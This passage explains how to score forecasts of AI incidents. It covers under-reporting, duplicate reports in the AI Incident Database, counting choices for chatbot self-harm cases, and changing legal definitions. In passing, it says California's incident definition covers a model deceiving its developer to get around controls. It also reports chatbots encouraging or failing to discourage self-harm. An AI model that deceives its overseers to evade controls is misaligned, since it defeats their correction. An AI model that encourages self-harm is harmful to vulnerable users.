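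If some incidents go unrecorded, low forecasts score better than they should. In the running example, the true frequency is 10 incidents per 10,000 system-years. In the long run, the Brier score ranks Low above Accurate if the recorded frequency is below 5.5, or 55% of the true frequency. The logarithmic score does so if the recorded frequency is below 39% of the true one. Investigators may not trace every billion-dollar loss to an AI system, even though such losses are hard to hide. Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

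Duplicate reports have the opposite effect. As of March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). An evaluator who mistook reports for incidents would count about 40 incidents per 10,000 system-years in the running example instead of 10. That is just enough for High to beat Accurate under the logarithmic score, though not under the Brier score. A severe incident would probably attract far more than four reports.

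The database groups reports by incident, which avoids this mistake, but one entry can still describe anything from one case to thousands. Mengesha and colleagues looked for evidence of how often chatbots encouraged self-harm by US users or failed to discourage it. The apparent growth from 2024 to 2025 depends on what they counted.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
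| Separate individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Instances of harm described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Harmful conversations, estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The jump in the fourth row comes almost entirely from two entries that describe general patterns instead of individual cases. The last row relies heavily on figures from OpenAI, which Mengesha and colleagues extend to other companies' chatbots. They also estimate that conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. A forecast that chatbots would become safer and a forecast of a tenfold rise in reports could therefore both have been right.

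Severity is even harder to score. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries in the AI Incident Database have basic details, such as a date and a description, but that contributors fill in the optional labels for the type of harm inconsistently. An evaluator who wanted to weight incidents by damage would often have to estimate the damage first. Errors in those estimates would affect the ranking, especially if one large loss dominated the total.

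Definitions can also change while a question is open. An early version of New York's RAISE Act defined safety incidents by thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopted California's definition. That definition includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is harmed. A forecaster who had given a low probability to "an incident under the New York law" could therefore score worse than one who had given a higher probability, because the law was amended.

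New laws in California and New York may not improve the public record of severe incidents much. Mengesha and colleagues note that the laws require a few large developers to report such incidents to the authorities, but don't require anyone to publish the reports. Evaluators outside government may therefore have to keep relying on the news. They can at least decide which record and definition to use, and when to take the final count, before forecasters begin. They can also keep a copy of the data they used so that later revisions don't change the scores unnoticed.
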